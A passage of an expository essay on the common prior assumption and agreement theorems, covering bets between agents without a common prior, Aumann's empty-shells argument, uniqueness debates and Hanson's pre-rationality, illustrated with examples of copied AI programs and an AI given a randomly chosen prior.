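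The four-state example from the previous section makes a convenient test. Ann's cells were {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's were {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and their posteriors came from a common prior of 1/4 for every state. Suppose instead that when Bob can't tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart, he gives state 1 a probability of 1/2 and states 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each. Ann still considers the two states in each of her cells equally likely. Any prior that fits Ann's posteriors must make states 1 and 2 equally likely, and any prior that fits Bob's must make state 1 twice as likely as state 2 (unless it gives both states probability 0, which would force it to give 3 and 4 probability 0 too). No common prior is possible, so there should be a bet. Here is one:

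| State | Payment from Ann to Bob |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −5 |
| 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 |

In states 1 to 3, Bob expects to gain 4/2 − 5/4 − 2/4 = 1/4. In state 4, he knows he will gain 1. Ann expects to gain (5 − 4)/2 = 1/2 in her first cell and (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 in her second. In every state, both expect to gain, so it is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

The test applies to posteriors, and agents can pass it without having started from the same prior. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* gives an example with eight states. One agent starts with a probability of 1/9 for each of the first six states and 1/6 for each of the last two. The other starts with 1/16 for each of the first four and 3/16 for each of the last four. The first agent then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each now considers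 the states it has not ruled out equally likely, just as if both had begun with 1/8 for every state. No bet can attract both of them in every state. Before they learned anything, however, they would have bet on whether the state was one of the first four, because the first agent gave that a probability of 4/9 and the second gave it 1/4. Morris originally took the theorem to show that differences in prior beliefs do not always lead to trade.

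Once fully transparent agents have pooled their evidence, they have little room for hidden differences of this kind. Each agent has only one cell left that could contain the true state and one posterior within it, so each of Samet's convex sets shrinks to a single point. If the two points differ at all, there is a bet that both agents expect to gain from.

Hellman also limits how attractive the bets can be, using the *prior distance*, δ, which measures how far apart the agents' sets of priors are. No bet with payments of at most one unit can give every agent an expected gain of more than δ in every state. For Ann at 0.6 and Bob at 0.4, δ is 0.2, so their even bet is the best available. If δ were below one in a billion, they might have to stake billions of dollars for each to expect more than a few pennies.

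The converse can fail in models with infinitely many states. *A Converse to the Agreement Theorem* (Feinberg, 1995) proves that a missing common prior leads to common knowledge of disagreement in a variety of cases, but also gives an example in which it doesn't.

### What Ann expects Bob to expect

Another test for a common prior doesn't involve money. Take an event and ask for Bob's probability of it. Ann may not know that number, but she can form an expectation of it. Bob can then form an expectation of Ann's expectation, and so on. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, proved that every such sequence settles down to a value that is common knowledge, as long as each agent keeps getting further turns. If no public event is smaller than the full set of states, a common prior exists exactly when, for each event, all the sequences settle on the same value. That value is the event's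 probability under the common prior. (Samet assumes for simplicity that nobody gives the true state probability 0.)

In the four-state example, let the event be that the state is 1 or 4. Ann's probability for it is 1/2 in both of her cells, so a sequence that starts with her stays at 1/2. This is what happens if it starts with Bob:

| | Bob gives states 1, 2 and 3 equal probability | Bob gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 |
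|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability | 1/3 in states 1–3, 1 in state 4 | 1/2 in states 1–3, 1 in state 4 |
| Ann's expectation of it | 1/3 in states 1–2, 2/3 in states 3–4 | 1/2 in states 1–2, 3/4 in states 3–4 |
| Bob's expectation of that | 4/9 in states 1–3, 2/3 in state 4 | 9/16 in states 1–3, 3/4 in state 4 |
| Eventual value | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The sequence in the left-hand column ends at 1/2, whoever starts. In the right-hand column, where the sequence ends depends on who starts, which confirms that Ann and Bob have no common prior.

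Each step replaces the values in a cell with their average, so the gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks until all the values are equal. With a common prior, averaging never changes the mean under that prior, so every sequence ends at that mean. Without one, no single prior produces both Ann's weights and Bob's, and the final value can depend on the order of averaging.

When transparent agents have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, neither has to average over possible values of the other's probability. Ann knows that Bob's probability is 0.4, so her expectation of it is 0.4, and Bob's expectation of her expectation is also 0.4. The sequence that starts with Bob's probability therefore stays at 0.4, and the one that starts with Ann's stays at 0.6.

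### How often posteriors fit a common prior

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, study how restrictive the common prior assumption is by holding the agents' partitions fixed and varying their posteriors. The answer depends on whether the partitions are *tight*. Roughly, they are tight if no agent could learn more without the group also gaining common knowledge. In a finite model with tight partitions, any posteriors fit a common prior. If the partitions are not tight, the posteriors that fit one are "nowhere dense". Any posteriors that fit have others arbitrarily close to them that don't, and those others still don't fit after any sufficiently small change.

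If the only public event is the full set of states, one can check for tightness by counting cells. Two agents with *m* states can have at most *m* + 1 cells between them, and their partitions are tight exactly when they reach that number. In the four-state example, Ann and Bob have two cells each, one short of the five they need. If Bob could also distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 3, they would have five. Ann's posteriors would then fix the relative probability of states 1 and 2 and that of states 3 and 4, while Bob's would fix that of states 2 and 3. These three ratios determine a common prior, and the posteriors fix no other ratio that could conflict with them. In the original example, Ann's and Bob's posteriors both fix the relative probability of states 1 and 2, so the two agents can disagree about it.

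In the models Harsanyi introduced, every combination of the agents' private information is possible. Hellman and Samet show that only trivial models of this kind are tight. Economists therefore rely on the common prior assumption most in models where posteriors rarely satisfy it.

Pooling evidence leads to the same problem. If *m* states remain after Ann and Bob have shared everything, they have one cell each, for a total of two, but they need *m* + 1. They reach that number only if a single state remains, and then they have nothing left to disagree about. The result leaves out where priors come from, and two agents could have identical priors for a good reason, so it does not show that agents with the same prior are rare in practice.

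### Disagreements that look like differences in information

*Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) shows that, in a finite model, no finite number of questions about what each agent thinks the other thinks is enough to reveal whether they have a common prior. Suppose Ann owns an asset worth either 1 or 2. She gives the lower value a probability of 2/3, so she expects the asset to be worth 4/3. Bob gives the lower value a probability of 1/3, so he expects it to be worth 5/3. They have different priors and no private information, and it is common knowledge that both would expect to gain if Bob bought the asset for 3/2.

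Lipman then constructs a second pair of agents who share a prior but give the same answers as the first pair for as many levels as one likes. For two levels, eight equally likely states are enough. The asset is worth 1 in states *a*₁ to *a*₄ and 2 in states *b*₁ to *b*₄.

| Ann's cells | Bob's cells |
|---|---|
| {*a*₁, *a*₂, *b*₁} | {*a*₁, *b*₁, *b*₂} |
| {*a*₃, *a*₄, *b*₂} | {*a*₂, *b*₃, *b*₄} |
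| {*b*₃, *b*₄} | {*a*₃, *a*₄} |

Suppose the state is *a*₁. Ann gives the lower value probability 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3, as before, and each knows the other's probability. But Ann can't rule out *a*₂. In *a*₂, Bob couldn't rule out *b*₃, where Ann would know that the asset is worth 2. So she isn't sure that he knows her probability. Each extra level of agreement with the original pair doubles the number of states, and no matter how many levels are added, the imitation fails at some higher level.

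If we know the agents' beliefs only to a finite depth, we can rule out a common prior only when they disagree about what is impossible. If Ann were certain that the asset was worth 1, and also certain that Bob gave this probability 0, no common prior could explain her beliefs. Otherwise, Lipman proves, some model with a common prior reproduces the agents' beliefs to any finite depth. In this sense there is a common prior arbitrarily close to any set of beliefs. Hellman and Samet reached a seemingly opposite result because they kept the agents' information fixed, whereas Lipman adds new states and private information until the disagreement looks like a difference in evidence. Lipman also warns that agents whose beliefs are close in this sense can behave very differently.

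Full transparency would distinguish the eight-state model from the original pair it imitates. In the model, Ann and Bob could combine their cells, learn that the state was *a*₁ or *b*₁, and agree on a probability of 1/2. The original pair would still assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 after reading each other's complete records.

### A Dutch book against two people

A bookmaker can profit from Ann and Bob without knowing anything about the coin. The bookmaker sells Ann a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and buys an identical ticket from Bob for 0.45. Ann values the ticket at 0.6 and Bob values it at 0.4, so both expect to gain.

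| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| Bob | −0.55 | +0.45 |
| Bookmaker | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The usual argument for calling a single agent irrational is that the agent is open to a sure loss of this kind, known as a Dutch book. If this argument also applies to a pair of agents, then Ann and Bob are irrational, and rational agents must share a prior.

But neither Ann nor Bob is certain to lose. Ann wins if the coin lands heads, and Bob wins if it lands tails. Each expects to gain 0.05 and expects the other to lose 0.15. Only their combined wealth is sure to fall, and this shows a fault in either person only if we also assume that each should care about the total.

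Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, adopt a requirement of this kind for the players of a game, which they call joint coherence. It requires the players as a group, like a single rational agent, to leave an outsider no opportunity for arbitrage, or riskless profit. A weakened form of the common prior assumption then becomes, as they put it, a theorem instead of an axiom. But Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, describe the no-arbitrage principle as characterising rationality "at the market level". A market in which Ann and Bob trade at different prices is inefficient, but that does not make either of them unreasonable.

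Whether someone is losing also depends on whose beliefs are used to judge the bets. Morris proves a related result about "money pumps", in which an outsider with their own prior looks for bets they expect to profit from. The agents are safe only if the outsider shares their prior too. If Ann and Bob both gave heads a probability of 0.6, an outsider at 0.5 would sell them tickets at 0.6 and expect to profit. Ann and Bob would consider that price fair, and the result doesn't imply that the outsider is right about the coin.

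Without some restriction on who counts as part of the group, the argument also implies that people are at fault when they aren't. Suppose Carol is certain that the coin will land heads and Dave is certain that it will land tails. Whatever Ann believes, a bookmaker can pair her with at least one of them and make a sure profit, and she can't be at fault for that. A defender of the argument would reply that it concerns only rational agents and that Carol and Dave are too dogmatic to qualify. But Bob isn't dogmatic, and excluding him because his prior differs from Ann's would assume the conclusion. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker can exploit any two people with different degrees of belief, and that such differences are not always a sign of irrationality.

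Even if Ann and Bob accept that they ought to agree, the argument doesn't determine which probability they should agree on. They would be safe from the bookmaker whether they both moved to 0.5 or to 0.99. And if Ann adopted Bob's 0.4, she would be willing to sell a ticket for 0.45 even though she now thinks it is worth 0.6.

The best reply in defense of the argument is that Ann and Bob are wasting money. If they traded the ticket directly at 0.50, each would end up 0.05 better off than with the bookmaker, whichever way the coin landed. They can see this without pooling their money or agreeing about anything. Agents who can deal with each other and know each other's priors have no good reason to leave this profit to a third party.

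But they can fix the problem by betting with each other, without either changing their prior. Suppose each has 100 units and puts the same value on every doubling of their wealth, so that an extra unit matters less the richer they are. At even odds, each then wants to stake exactly 20. After the bet, Ann will have 120 if the coin lands heads and 80 if it lands tails. To her, an extra unit paid only on heads is worth 0.6/120, and an extra unit paid only on tails is worth 0.4/80, which is the same. The same calculation works for Bob with heads and tails swapped. Both now regard even odds as fair for any small further bet, so the bookmaker has no difference in prices left to exploit.

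Ann still thinks the coin will land heads with probability 0.6, Bob still thinks 0.4, and each can see this in the other's records. But anyone who watched them trade from then on might conclude that both gave heads a probability of 1/2, because trades reveal *risk-neutral probabilities*. As Nau explains in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, these are products of an agent's probabilities and the relative value to that agent of extra money in each outcome. Ann's and Bob's risk-neutral probabilities now match, so as a pair they pass the bookmaker's test.

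## Two identical programs that do not yet know who they are

Ann and Bob can protect themselves from a bookmaker without sharing a prior, so arguments about betting don't establish the Harsanyi doctrine. Harsanyi's own case for it is more direct. It has roughly four steps:

1. A rational agent has a reason for each of its probabilities.
2. Only information can be a reason to think something more or less likely.
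3. Agents with the same information therefore have the same reasons.
4. So they have the same probabilities.

In Aumann's 1987 version, people who have "always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann counted upbringing and genetic makeup as information. Otherwise, one could easily object that two people can read the same report and disagree because one grew up in a more cautious family.

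Harsanyi stated the doctrine with varying strength. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he called a game consistent if conditioning one basic probability distribution can produce all the players' beliefs. He showed that this distribution is then essentially unique, and recommended consistent models unless there were special reasons against them. Elsewhere, according to Hédoin, he held that a rational decision-maker can use only one set of probabilities in a given situation, and proposed criteria such as indifference and simplicity for finding it. (How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to state it.)

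Hédoin objects that such criteria can't settle what other people will do. Suppose Ann wants to predict a choice that depends on Bob's beliefs. If Bob doesn't follow the criteria, she will predict badly by assuming that he does, so she should rely on them only if she expects him to use them too. Full transparency would let her check whether he does. But if she found that Bob had formed his prior in some other way, she could predict him but still wouldn't know whether his way was irrational.

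### The empty shells

Aumann's 1985 working paper contained a bolder argument, which he removed before publication. Gilboa's *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (1992) records the argument and Aumann's reason for dropping it.

Ann and Bob differ today partly because they have had different experiences. At birth, each has a prior and no experience to condition it on, but they still differ because they have different genes. The argument therefore starts earlier, with an intelligent being that can do logic and mathematics but doesn't yet know which person it will become. Aumann called this being an *empty shell*. When a shell learns that it has Ann's genes, it conditions on this and becomes Ann, with her tastes and probabilities. Before that, nothing distinguishes one shell from another, so Aumann concluded that "they must have the same priors". Philosophers had used similar beings before.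 John Rawls, for example, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be.

Gilboa thought the conclusion was intuitive but didn't follow. If nothing distinguishes the shells, inferring that they are alike requires a further principle, the principle of insufficient reason, or indifference. He also noticed that the argument starts from a slanted question, because it takes a difference between two people and looks for a time before it arose. Someone could just as well ask why two people share a belief and look for a time when they differed. Some economists do this when they study how repeated observation brings different priors together.

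Aumann wanted a starting point with no content, so that all content would come from later information. Two shells with different priors would already have content. But Gilboa pointed out that saying their priors are identical has content too, and that even for a single shell, it is unclear which prior would have none.

It is also hard to say what a shell's prior would be. Decision theorists usually define an agent's probabilities by the choices it would make, such as the bets it would accept. A shell that only does logic and mathematics doesn't want anything, so it has no preferences between bets. One can give it preferences by letting it care about whichever person it becomes, as much as that person will care about themselves, but these preferences concern choices that nobody will ever face.

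### "I am smarter"

Gilboa considered these difficulties less serious than a flaw that Aumann himself found in 1986. Suppose the two shells are computer programs, *a* and *b*, with identical text that includes the line "I am smarter." That line gives them opposite beliefs about the world, because program *a* is certain that *a* is smarter than *b*, while program *b* is certain that *b* is smarter than *a*.

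In Gilboa's terms, the two programs are subjectively but not objectively identical, because they differ once we replace "I" in each program with that program's name. The empty shells argument shows at most that the shells are subjectively identical, but a common prior requires them to be objectively identical.

Gilboa granted that perfect reasoners would never think themselves smarter than other perfect reasoners, but replaced the line with "I am more likely to become player 1 than the other shell is." Perfect reasoning doesn't rule out this belief. To rule it out, one has to assume that the shells are unbiased between themselves and others, which is a second use of the principle of indifference.

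If the programs used names instead of the word "I", each would also need a line telling it which program it is, such as "I am *a*", and their texts would then differ. Without that line, program *a* would not know whose interests to pursue, and Gilboa doubted that anything so ignorant of itself could count as an intelligent reasoner.

Still emptier shells, which do not yet know their names, could learn them from a message only if the shells already differed. Gilboa imagined an angel who whispers "You are Yisrael" in one shell's ear and "You are David" in the other's. A shell can use this message only if it already knows that it is the one attached to that ear, in which case it was never in the same position as the other shell. If both shells instead hear a radio announce that the shell by the window is David, this helps only a shell that knows it is by the window. Shells that were identical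 before the broadcast and process it in the same way will be identical afterwards.

Gilboa concluded that nobody can tell a reasoner who it is unless it already has some notion of itself. Rational shells can therefore never be in identical positions unless they overlook something that would let them tell themselves apart. (He did not mean this to explain how children learn who they are; an infant can learn its name without reasoning about whose ear heard it.) The same difficulty affects arguments, such as Rawls's, that start from people who don't know who they are.

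### Two copies of one AI program

Suppose an engineer installs the same AI program on machines 1 and 2. Each machine has a temperature sensor, and exactly one of the two sensors works. The program starts with these probabilities:

| | Sensor 1 works | Sensor 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| I am on machine 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| I am on machine 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The program is 90 percent confident that its own sensor works. Before either copy knows which machine it is on, both give "sensor 1 works" a probability of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Each then reads its machine's number from a local file. The copy on machine 1 raises that probability to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and the copy on machine 2 lowers it to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

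Both copies conditioned correctly on the same table, and inspecting each other would not make them agree. If the first copy opens the second's file, it finds the "2" it expected. The second already knows that the first is on machine 1. They have nothing left to tell each other, yet they disagree by 80 percentage points about which sensor works, and both would willingly bet on it.

One copy learned "I am on machine 1" and the other learned "I am on machine 2", so a defender of the Harsanyi doctrine could say that this difference still comes from information. But agents can't pool such information, since each statement is true only of the copy that makes it. Aumann's theorem doesn't help either, because the states in his model describe the world without using "I", and once the copies know where they are, they have different priors over such states.

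The copies would have agreed if the program had treated the questions "which machine am I on?" and "which sensor works?" as independent. With the same totals, every entry in the table would then have been 0.25, and both copies would have stayed at 0.5 after reading the file. The program in the table already gives each machine and each sensor a probability of one half, but its copies still disagree. For them to agree, it must also give its own sensor the same probability of working as the other one. This is a reasonable requirement, but it is the assumption Gilboa identified, and coherence alone doesn't require it.

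The example also fits his point about the angel. Each copy could learn where it was only because it already thought of one file as its own. If the program was deterministic and both copies had received the same message, such as "the copy on machine 1 has the newer processor", they would have kept giving the same probability to every sentence.

The copies must therefore assign the same probabilities to sentences that don't use words like "I", "here" or "now", as long as they have received the same inputs and neither has used information about its own position. They can disagree about which of them is more reliable, which will run longer, and anything they infer from those beliefs. They can also want different outcomes. For example, two copies of a program that tries to maximise "my score" are competitors.

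Where the copies have to agree, it is because they are copies. If the engineer changed the second copy's probability for a coin landing heads from 0.6 to 0.4, the two would disagree, and nothing in either program would show which number was right. Hédoin cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who similarly attributes common priors among people to a common culture.

Conditioning on the other copy's program gives neither copy a reason to give up its 0.9. As soon as each knew that there were two copies, it knew that the same line in the table had made the other just as confident of the opposite, and that one of them must be wrong. An argument that they should give it up needs a further premise about how an agent should regard the source of its own prior, and Hanson later supplied one.

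### Whether there has to be a time before the evidence

There was never a time when the two programs were empty shells. Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* extends this worry to common priors in general, objecting that a prior stage can lack meaning. The strength of this objection depends on which of two ways one reads Aumann's model.

On one reading, the model describes only what the players believe now. Ann has a probability for rain, a belief about Bob's probability for rain, a belief about what he believes about hers, and so on. These beliefs form her *belief hierarchy*. Game theorists can represent everyone's hierarchies with a set of states, but only one state is real, and the others just record what the players think. In a passage Hédoin quotes, Gul calls the priors over these states "artifacts of a notational device". If so, it would be hard to say what accepting equal priors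 commits someone to.

On the other reading, the players actually held these priors at some earlier time. This gives the priors a clear meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that they were the same or that any player knew another's. Gul also objects that the players would have needed to assign probabilities to their own future choices.

Aumann replied in 1998 with a model in which a player receives new information. He proved that the players have a common prior if players with the same information have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. He defended his hypothetical earlier stage by noting that axiomatic theories often rely on situations that never existed. If players at some real earlier time had different priors, he would look for a difference in information and a still earlier stage, possibly hypothetical, at which they agreed. He saw "no evidence or even argument" that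 it is tenable for players simply to have different priors and know it.

Hédoin finds the reply circular, because the first condition is the Harsanyi doctrine itself. He also thinks it is easy to find people who have the same information and still disagree, and gives sports betting as an example. But two people who bet on a match have rarely seen exactly the same things, which weakens the example. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because Aumann's theorem shows that a hypothetical stage is enough to state the doctrine but gives no reason to believe the doctrine.

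The two copies actually went through a stage before the evidence, because the engineer installed the table on a particular day. Gul's second reading therefore applies to them, rather than his first. Their priors have a clear meaning, but they were the same only because the engineer installed the same table in both copies.

### A common prior defined by present beliefs

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, tried to answer Gul by defining the assumption entirely in terms of what agents believe now. They illustrate the problem with one of Gul's examples. Ann knows whether it is raining, and Bob doesn't. Bob's probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann doesn't know which, and thinks the two are equally likely. All of this is common knowledge.

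No common prior can produce these beliefs. Ann's beliefs require "rain, and Bob at 0.4" to be as likely as "rain, and Bob at 0.5", and the same holds for dry weather. When Bob is at 0.5, his beliefs require rain and dry weather to be equally likely, so all four combinations must be equally likely. But when Bob is at 0.4, his beliefs require dry weather to be one and a half times as likely as rain.

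Aumann's theorem doesn't detect this. Apart from events that are certain to happen or certain not to, there is no event for which both agents' probabilities are common knowledge. But Ann and Bob do disagree about the value of the following ticket, with payments in cents:

| | Bob is at 0.4 | Bob is at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| Dry | 20 | 2 |

Ann expects to receive 11 cents whether or not it is raining, since (0 + 22)/2 and (20 + 2)/2 are both 11. Bob expects 12 cents whether his probability is 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 20, or 0.5, which gives (22 + 2)/2. It is therefore common knowledge that Ann values the ticket at 11 cents and Bob values it at 12.

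Bonanno and Nehring generalise from this. Two agents are in *Comprehensive Agreement* if there is no aspect of their beliefs on which it is common knowledge that they differ. An aspect can be the probability of an event, the expected value of a ticket, or the set of actions that look best. Being certain does not count as an aspect. If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Ann hasn't, it can be common knowledge that he is certain and she isn't, but they don't disagree. To exclude such cases, Bonanno and Nehring require that if two sets of probabilities match in some aspect, every mixture of them matches too. Certainty fails this test because an even mixture of "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" is not certain of either.

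Bonanno and Nehring prove that two agents are in Comprehensive Agreement exactly when some common prior fits their beliefs. That prior may give the actual state a probability of zero. To rule this out, we must also assume that neither agent believes anything false and that they commonly believe this. With three or more agents, the definition of Comprehensive Agreement has to use bets with a different payment for each person, and they are unsure whether this can be understood without an earlier stage.

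Their definition gives the common prior assumption a meaning that requires no earlier stage. But when every agent's beliefs are common knowledge, as they are for fully transparent agents, the assumption requires their beliefs to be identical. If Ann and Bob are fully transparent, and Ann assigns an event probability 0.6 while Bob assigns it 0.4, they violate the assumption. The theorem does not settle whether rational agents have to satisfy it.

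Bonanno and Nehring remark that few people object to the Harsanyi doctrine when it applies to one person at different times. If that person never forgets anything, the doctrine amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating. *Superconditioning* (2024) develops this comparison using the *reflection principle*, on which a person's present probability is a weighted average of the probabilities they might come to have. A general form of this principle holds exactly when conditioning can represent the change from a prior to a set of possible posteriors. The paper also characterises common priors by a similar coherence between different sets of posteriors. Ann has good reason to keep her opinions in line with those she expects to have tomorrow, because she expects to reach them by learning. She doesn't expect to reach Bob's opinions that way, so she lacks that reason to fit hers to his.

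### Personal tastes and impersonal probabilities

*The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) surveys the arguments for and against the assumption, starting from Aumann's question of why economists let utilities differ from person to person but not probabilities.

The usual reasons for assuming a common prior are pragmatic. Some economists fear that "anything can happen" without one, though Hellman credits Morris with resisting that claim. According to Hédoin, others prefer to treat apparent differences in priors as mistakes in processing information, or to build them into people's utilities.

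Rescaling Ann's and Bob's utilities can give them a common prior, but this doesn't settle whether rational agents must share one. Ann, who gives heads a probability of 0.6, values a bet at 0.6 times its utility to her if the coin lands heads plus 0.4 times its utility if it lands tails. We could instead set both probabilities to 0.5 and say that she cares 1.2 times as much about what happens after heads and 0.8 times as much after tails. The products are unchanged, so she makes the same choices. If we do the same for Bob with the factors swapped, the two have a common prior. As the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* points out, this would equally justify assuming that priors differ. People also distinguish how likely something is from how much they want it, so they can't freely trade one for the other.

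One of Savage's postulates is, roughly, that the probability of an event doesn't depend on the prize offered if it happens. Aumann took this as a sign that Savage thought probabilities existed in the mind independently of preferences. Savage also wanted probabilities that could serve scientific induction, with no place for optimism or pessimism. He said he would welcome any further criteria of reasonable judgment, and Aumann suggested one, that risk-averse agents with exactly the same information and common knowledge of their rationality never bet against each other except to hedge. Aumann thought it "just possible" that Savage would have accepted this. But someone who thinks Ann and Bob can be rational with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 will reject this criterion for the same reason they reject the common prior doctrine.

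Probabilities, unlike tastes, can be criticized as inaccurate. The coin will land one way or the other, and either Ann's or Bob's probability will turn out to have been closer to the result. It doesn't follow that one of them was unreasonable before the toss.

### How many attitudes the evidence permits

Step 4 of Harsanyi's argument assumes that the same reasons can't support two different probabilities. This is very nearly the uniqueness thesis. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* defines a *permissive case* as a proposition and a body of evidence for which at least two attitudes are permissible. Permissivists, who reject uniqueness, hold that at least one such case exists.

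Suppose uniqueness is false for probabilities, so that some body of evidence permits assigning heads either 0.6 or 0.4. Ann and Bob could then both have that evidence, with Ann assigning 0.6 and Bob 0.4. Both would be fully rational, and neither would have information the other lacks. The Harsanyi doctrine rules this out, so it can survive only if something prevents Ann and Bob from assigning different probabilities that the evidence permits.

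A rule of coordination could satisfy the doctrine without uniqueness. Drivers may keep to the left or the right, but all drivers on the same road have to choose the same side. Similarly, perhaps many priors are permissible as long as everyone adopts the same one. The uniqueness thesis, as Lederman states it, also covers agents who might have existed but don't, and nobody needs to coordinate with them. But drivers who choose different sides will crash, whereas Ann and Bob can each act on their own probability and even trade to their mutual satisfaction, so it is hard to see why rational belief would require coordination.

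Lederman describes a moderate form of uniqueness that applies only to certain people and subjects, such as scientists with similar training in their own field. This version is plausible, but the scientists' shared prior then comes from their training, much as the two copies' prior came from the engineer.

Permissivists usually argue that there is more than one fully rational way to reason from evidence, and that these ways sometimes lead to different conclusions. *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* (Willard-Kyle 2016) defends an extreme version on which two people with the same evidence can rationally hold contradictory beliefs. One of its arguments is that people with different interests need not endorse all the same hypotheses.

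Examples of sensible people who disagree don't refute uniqueness by themselves. *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* takes the thesis to concern only ideal rationality, so two people with the same evidence and different opinions may both be rational to some degree. Cases where the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability don't refute it either. Lederman notes that a defender of uniqueness can replace the single prior with a set of priors. All fully rational agents would then have the same range of probabilities for heads, say 0.4 to 0.6, and Ann and Bob would both be at fault for being too precise.

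Defenders of uniqueness find it odd for Ann to stay at 0.6 while admitting that 0.4 would have been just as rational on the same evidence. Her number seems to be an accident of where she started. A permissivist can reply that Ann considers Bob's number equally reasonable but expects it to be less accurate. By her own probabilities, the expected squared error of 0.6 is 0.24, and that of 0.4 is 0.28. By Bob's probabilities, the two figures are reversed, so each expects to do worse by switching.

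## An AI whose prior was chosen by a coin toss

A permissivist can accept that Ann stays at 0.6 because she has to start somewhere, but this is harder to accept if she learns that someone picked her starting point at random. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines you finding out that someone stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. You would probably want to reverse the change, even if the new prior was coherent. So an agent's beliefs about where its prior came from can count against that prior.

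In his argument for common priors, Hanson starts from this idea and concludes that two agents can keep different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from.

### Pre-priors and pre-rationality

Hanson adds a set of *pre-states* to the standard model so that agents can reason about where their priors came from. A pre-state specifies an ordinary state, such as "the coin lands heads", and which prior each agent has. Agent *i*'s *pre-prior*, *qᵢ*, assigns a probability to every pre-state. It represents what the agent would have believed, before having any prior, about the world and about who would get which prior. Hanson attributes these beliefs to an imaginary *pre-agent*, who then learns which prior everyone received.

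An agent is *pre-rational* if its prior is what its pre-agent would believe after learning this. For agents with priors *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and for every ordinary event *E*,

*qᵢ*(*E* | *p*₁, …, *pₙ*) = *pᵢ*(*E*).

Different agents are allowed to have different pre-priors.

Hanson's two theorems follow almost immediately, because the right-hand side contains agent *i*'s prior and no other agent's. If the pre-agent knows *pᵢ* and then learns the other priors, the probability of *E* is *pᵢ*(*E*) whatever those priors are. The first theorem follows, that given an agent's own prior, every ordinary event is independent of the other agents' priors. And since the probability is *pᵢ*(*E*) for every combination of the other priors, it must also be *pᵢ*(*E*) before the pre-agent learns any of them. This gives the second theorem, *qᵢ*(*E* | *pᵢ*) = *pᵢ*(*E*).

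A pre-rational agent must therefore treat its own prior as a guide to what happens in the world. It can treat other priors as a guide only to the extent that they vary along with its own.

Hanson also derives a corollary about swapping priors. Suppose there are two agents and two different priors, *R* and *S*. Applying the condition to both ways of handing them out gives

*q*₁(*E* | agent 1 has *R* and agent 2 has *S*) = *R*(*E*)

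*q*₁(*E* | agent 1 has *S* and agent 2 has *R*) = *S*(*E*).

If agent 1 thinks *E* is equally likely in both cases, the left-hand sides are equal, so *R*(*E*) = *S*(*E*). An agent who thinks *E* is independent of who got which prior can therefore be pre-rational only if the two priors agree about *E*. By Bayes' rule, *E* is independent in this sense if the agent thinks the two assignments are equally likely if *E* happens and also equally likely if it doesn't.

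### Two astronomers and two siblings

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data. One thinks the universe is probably open and infinite, and the other thinks it is probably closed and finite. They consider themselves good Bayesians and attribute the disagreement to their priors. By the corollary, neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors regardless of the universe's size. Each must think that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior does not track the truth in this way.

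It is hard to think of a process that would justify such a belief. Suppose there were a gene for optimism and another for pessimism, and a sister and brother each had an even chance of inheriting either one, independently of each other. The optimism gene makes its carrier give a good harvest a prior probability of 0.6, and the pessimism gene makes it 0.4. For the siblings to be pre-rational, their pre-priors must give a good harvest these probabilities:

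| Sister's gene | Brother's gene | Sister's pre-prior | Brother's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Optimism | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Optimism | Pessimism | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pessimism | Optimism | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pessimism | Pessimism | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sister's numbers depend only on her own gene, and the brother's only on his. When their genes differ, so do their pre-priors, because each thinks the harvest is correlated with their own gene. Under Mendel's laws, which gene a child inherits has nothing to do with the harvest, so all four numbers in a column should be the same. The siblings therefore can't be pre-rational if they accept Mendel's laws and these genes determine their probabilities.

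Hanson accepts that a prior may reflect the average attitude of the species. People might all have been more pessimistic if humans had evolved in a harsher environment, and the argument doesn't require them to correct for that. But the average is the same for both siblings, so it can't explain why they differ.

### The programmer's coin

In 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai replaced the genes with a simpler mechanism. In his example, a programmer is building an AI that will have to predict a coin toss. The programmer first tosses another, fair coin. If it lands heads, the AI gets a prior of 0.6 for heads on the second toss, and if it lands tails, the AI gets 0.4. The two tosses are independent.

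Suppose the AI gets 0.6, reads about pre-rationality, and asks how it came to have this prior. The programmer explains. The AI now needs a pre-prior, and the obvious one treats the tosses as independent:

| Installed prior and later toss | Independent tosses | Pre-rational |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, heads | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, tails | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4, heads | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4, tails | 0.2 | 0.3 |

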